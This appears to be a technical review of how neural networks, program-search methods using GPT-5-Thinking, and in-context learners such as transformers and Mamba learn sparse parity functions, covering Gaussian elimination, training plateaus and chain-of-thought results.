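| Networks trained from scratch or fine-tuned | 49.3–52.2 | 48.6–51.3 | 49.7–54.3 | 50.3–51.3 |
| GPT-5-Thinking asked for labels, no tools | 82 | 66 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-5-Thinking asked for labels, with tools | 99 | 88 | 75 | 79 |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 100 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

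Ordinary training failed even with more data. Singhal and colleagues trained a network with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples of the 10-bit parity. It fitted almost all of them, but its accuracy on new examples was 50.7%.

They also prove a lower bound for a version of SGD that changes one weight at a time and rounds each example's gradient to b bits. This version needs on the order of √N / 2ᵇ fresh examples to get the error below 1/4 on every parity of k bits out of n, where N is the number of possible k-bit subsets. For 10 bits out of 100, N is about 1.7 × 10¹³ and √N is about 4 million. At 16 bits of precision, the bound is about 60 examples, up to a constant factor, so it does not explain the failure with 100,000 examples. The bound also does not cover the network of Goel and colleagues, in which one example changes d + 1 weights at once.

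The difference that tools make suggests how LLM-PV succeeds. A model can guess the rule "count all the 1s", and GPT-5-Thinking found it without tools. But five guesses have almost no chance of finding which 10 of 100 bits matter, because there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets. The model has to compute the answer from the examples. The appendix records that it did this by setting up a system of linear equations modulo 2, the kind of problem Gaussian elimination solves, and solving it for the hidden bits.

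With 100 equations in 100 unknowns, such a system has a unique solution only about 29% of the time. Otherwise it usually has two or four solutions, but the correct one is easy to recognize because it uses only 10 bits, and a wrong choice would fail on the held-out examples.

So the learning algorithm ran inside the proposal step, and the resulting Python function was only the finished classifier. The language model did not have to discover elimination, a textbook method that its training data would have covered many times. This is the main difference from the 2022 theorem, which also covers learning algorithms nobody has thought of. Singhal and colleagues expect their method to need more proposals, or a way to refine them, as programs get longer or less familiar to the model. LLM-PV did no better than chance when the label was the parity of the output of SHA-256, a cryptographic function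 designed to look random.

### Reading the programs that a search finds

In their one remark about safety, Goel and colleagues warn that algorithms found by enumerating programs would by default be hard to interpret, and that using them is risky, especially if an algorithm "is not doing what one expects it to do". A validation set cannot rule this out, because it tests the algorithm only on the kind of data in the set. The maze network had perfect accuracy on mazes like those in its training set, and researchers discovered its trouble with other starting positions only when they tested them.

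A filter found by random restarts would be even harder to check. The learner keeps whichever filter scores best, and that filter may not have the structure of the one constructed in the proof. If it did, an expert could decode its table of states and moves. LLM-PV instead returns a few lines of Python. For a 10-bit parity, the code need only list ten positions and add up the bits there. A person can read the code, test it on unusual inputs and correct it.

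## From one learned algorithm to in-context learning, 2022 to 2026

Goel and colleagues concede that their network may have learned to solve a single parity rather than parities in general, so a filter that scores well on one problem may fail on the next. For example, if the hidden subset is the whole string, a filter can ignore the examples, count the 1s in each new input, and make no errors. It would score the same as elimination on any validation set from that problem. A small program is too small to store a random subset of a long string, so for most long parities the filter has to use the examples in some way, but it could still depend on a quirk of that one problem. The search is also wasteful because every new parity needs its own restarts.

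Goel and colleagues propose to fix this by searching over several problems at once. The method draws a few learning problems from some distribution, such as parities with different hidden subsets. It then runs a fixed number of random filters on every problem and keeps the one with the lowest average error. The filter that only counts 1s now fails, since it has 50% accuracy on all the other parities. They say that on the order of log(1/δ) problems are enough for the chosen filter, with high probability, to do nearly as well as the best small Turing machine on future problems from the same distribution. Learning a new parity then takes only one pass of SGD to fill the memory, with no further restarts.

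They sketch this in a paragraph and leave the details to future work. The chosen filter is also only as general as the distribution of problems. If every problem has two hidden bits among ten, there is no reason to choose elimination over a method that works only in such small cases.

### The same idea in a prompt

In-context learning has the same two levels. Training across many problems sets the model's weights, just as the search sets the RCNN's filter. The prompt then gives labelled examples from a new problem, and the model predicts the label of another input without changing its weights. The simpler version of the RCNN, which takes the whole training set as its input, is an in-context learner in this sense. The main difference is that gradient descent has to find the model's weights, whereas the RCNN relies on random restarts.

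Goel and colleagues cite Shivam Garg and colleagues, who introduced the standard experiment in August 2022 by training transformers from scratch on prompts that each contained examples of a different function. One task was linear regression, in which each label is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, with hidden weights. Like parity, this is a system of linear equations, and the trained transformers solved it well. But linear regression uses ordinary numbers instead of bits, so nearly correct weights give nearly correct predictions. A model can therefore improve gradually, which isn't possible with parity.

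Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, tested in-context learning on functions of bits. Each prompt used a newly drawn function, and the model had to predict each label from the examples before it. Transformers reached 100% accuracy on ANDs of subsets of 28 bits and 95% on three-term formulas in disjunctive normal form.

They failed on parities. The table shows percentage accuracy on the last of 140 examples, averaged over 1,280 prompts. For comparison, it includes a small network trained by gradient descent on a single prompt's examples, and a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the labels of the most similar earlier inputs.

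| Hidden subset | Possible subsets | Transformer | Small network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 bits | 45 | 53.7 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| 3 of 20 bits | 1,140 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 55.3 |
| Any of 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 49.2 |

The prompts held more than enough examples for elimination, which needs little more than 20 for 20 bits. Four other architectures did no better than the transformer, with accuracies between 47.6% and 52.0%.

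Even the 53.7% accuracy is not evidence of partial success, because a model can get about 55% without using the examples, by guessing the more likely answer for each input. For instance, if an input has five 1s and five 0s, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain exactly one 1, so "odd" is the better guess.

The transformers could compute a parity when the prompt identified the bits that mattered. Bhattamishra and colleagues started the prompt with one example for each bit in the hidden subset, in which that bit was 1 and all the others were 0. These examples reveal the subset directly. The transformers then labelled the remaining inputs perfectly, but they had not learned how to find the subset from random examples.

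The hardness results for averaged gradients do not explain this failure. They apply when the training target is one parity out of a huge family, but here it is a single fixed function that takes the examples and a new input and returns a label. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a transformer imitating gradient descent inside the prompt would have the same limits as gradient descent, but one that ran elimination would not. They found that the gradients fell close to zero after a few training steps, but left the exact reason open.

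### Changing the architecture or the training tasks

In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with two hidden bits among ten. Their transformers stayed at chance with up to 24 layers and a million training steps. Mamba, a state-space model, solved the task with two layers. It processes a prompt in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer has access to every earlier token. An otherwise ordinary transformer with one Mamba block in front learned almost as fast as Mamba.

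Park and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their suggestion that sequential computation gives Mamba its advantage. A variant of Mamba with a simpler update rule, S4, learned the task about as well, and S4's running summary can also be computed in parallel, as a convolution. The LSTM, an older network that does process its input one step at a time, had failed in the earlier study. Park and colleagues also mention the short convolution at the start of a Mamba block, which mixes neighbouring tokens. This explanation seems at least as plausible, because an example's input and label are separate tokens that the model has to combine before it can use them.

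Mamba's advantage may also disappear on longer strings. Park and colleagues cite a proof that learning d-bit parities takes either memory that grows faster than d or an impractical number of examples. Mamba's summary of its input has a fixed size, so it must eventually become too small as d grows.

Ordinary transformers can learn the task if they train on other tasks at the same time. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained a 12-layer transformer on mixtures of six tasks: two sparse parities on ten bits and four kinds of regression. The table shows the average number of training steps before the error began to fall.

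| Tasks trained together | 2 of 10 bits | 3 of 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000,000 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

Accuracy passed 95% soon afterwards. With all six tasks in the mixture, this took 3,000 steps for two hidden bits and 5,000 for three. The tasks shared each batch of 64 prompts equally, so the gain did not come from more data. With six tasks, the model left the plateau after about 25,000 prompts of two-bit parity, whereas a model trained on that task alone had trained on 64 million prompts without success.

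Kim and colleagues also tried full parity, in which the hidden subset can have any size. The model did not learn this task in a million steps when trained on it alone. They report that training on five tasks together shortened the plateau here too.

During the plateau, the model's accuracy on two-bit parity was about 55%, which is what it would get by guessing the more likely answer without using the examples. Kim and colleagues think that all the tasks share a hard-to-learn component, and that training on several tasks makes it easier to find. To test this, they trained a model on one task until it left the plateau, then switched it to another. The plateau on the second task was shorter than usual.

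They could not identify the shared component. An obvious candidate was the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, but training a model on a retrieval task that requires this circuit did not shorten the later plateaus much. Mixing tasks also does not always help. Adding quadratic regression did not speed up learning on a task based on random automata, although adding the automata task sped up learning on the regression.

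In the earlier failures, then, the transformer's design allowed a solution, but training on parity alone did not find it. Extra tasks would not help random restarts, because a single filter would then have to solve every task.

### Ten bits are few enough to check every answer

A model could succeed on these tasks without learning elimination, by testing every possible subset against the examples and using the one that fits. With ten bits there are only 45 pairs and 120 triples, and even full parity has only 1,024 possible subsets. A wrong pair matches a random example half the time, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong pair still fits is about one in 24,000.

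Checking every candidate does not scale as well as Gaussian elimination, and the reusable-filter proposal could select such a narrow method if its set of problems is narrow. Tests on full parity with 50 or 100 bits could show which method a model uses, which accuracy on ten bits cannot, because no model has room for 2⁵⁰ candidates.

Another weakness is that Kim and colleagues draw their test parities from the same small set as their training parities. There are only 45 pairs and thousands of prompts, so each pair appears many times in training. The model may have learned to recognize which familiar pair is in use rather than how to work out an unfamiliar one. The ANDs in the earlier study are a much better test because there are more than 22 trillion of them on 28 bits, so the model almost never sees the same one twice.

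### Whether elimination needs more depth

Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have failed because a transformer processes its input in parallel, while elimination "is not parallelizable". An ordinary transformer has the same number of layers however long the prompt is. The RCNN avoids this problem because its depth grows with the algorithm's running time.

The argument cannot explain the failures on ten bits. A model can check 45 candidates in parallel, without a long chain of steps. Elimination is also partly parallel. Each round picks one row and adds it to every other row with a 1 in a certain column, and all these additions can happen at once, so ten bits take about ten rounds. Park and colleagues used up to 24 layers, although a round might need more than one layer. The 12-layer transformer that learned from mixed tasks shows that 12 layers are enough for sparse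 parity on ten bits.

For longer strings, parallel methods can solve linear equations over bits faster than elimination. Ketan Mulmuley showed in the 1980s that many processors can find the rank of a d × d matrix, the number of independent rows, in about log² d steps, even in arithmetic modulo 2. Computing ranks is enough to find a hidden subset. An algorithm can test whether bit i belongs to the subset by adding the equation sᵢ = 1 and checking whether the system still has a solution, which it does exactly when including the labels as an extra column leaves the rank unchanged. All d tests can run at the same time.

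Still, log² d grows with d, so a transformer of fixed depth may well fail on long enough strings. The experiments so far have been too small to test this argument about scaling.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can do more sequential computation without more layers by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later tokens can build on earlier ones.

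Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, applied this to in-context learning. They trained transformers on some of the 45 possible parities of two bits out of ten and tested them on the rest. Without written steps, the transformers did only slightly better than chance on the held-out parities, no matter how many others they had trained on. With steps, accuracy became nearly perfect as the number of training parities grew.

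These models did learn a procedure for new parities, but the prompt made the problem much easier because every example included the intermediate steps as well as the final label. The first step was the value of the first hidden bit, so the model only had to find the input position that always matched it. The change from each step to the next revealed another hidden bit in the same way. Finding 50 hidden bits among 100 this way takes about 5,000 comparisons, whereas an exhaustive search would have to consider about 10²⁹ subsets. However, whoever writes the prompt must already know the hidden subset to produce the steps, while Gaussian elimination requires only the final labels.

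Two theoretical results use written steps for a simpler purpose, to train a transformer on one fixed parity. The trained weights store that parity's hidden subset, but the model has not learned how to find another. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024), the steps form a tree. The first steps compute the parities of pairs of hidden bits, and later steps combine those results in pairs until the last one gives the label, so a parity of 32 bits takes 31 steps.

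Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn such a parity in a single gradient update, if training supplies the correct earlier steps and slightly more than d² examples. This is possible because each step depends on only two earlier values. With bits written as +1 and −1, the product of the right two values always equals the correct result, so its average agreement with that result is 1. For nearly all other pairs, the average is close to 0, so the gradient can distinguish the right pair. Without the steps, the gradient for a parity of 32 bits would have to identify all 32 at once.

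They confirmed this with 100,000 examples of 64 bits, 32 of them hidden. A model trained only on final labels stopped improving almost immediately, but one trained with the correct intermediate steps solved the task. A model that had to build on its own earlier steps during training accumulated errors and failed, unless a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

The trained model still has to write all the steps each time it labels an input. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to do without them. Each step adds one hidden bit to the parity. Training begins with the full chain and then removes one step per phase, starting with the first. The model must then produce the next step directly, so in each phase it has to handle only one more bit than it already can. At the end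 it gives the correct parity of every possible input in a single pass, and the total training time is polynomial.

The theorem relies on a layer fixed in advance to output 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones, so the transformer only has to learn which bits to add. Ordinary transformers, which must also learn the operation, were less reliable in experiments on a related task, adding a sequence of numbers modulo n. Many learned to answer inputs like those in training without writing out steps, but on inputs with unusual totals they did worse than models that wrote out their steps.
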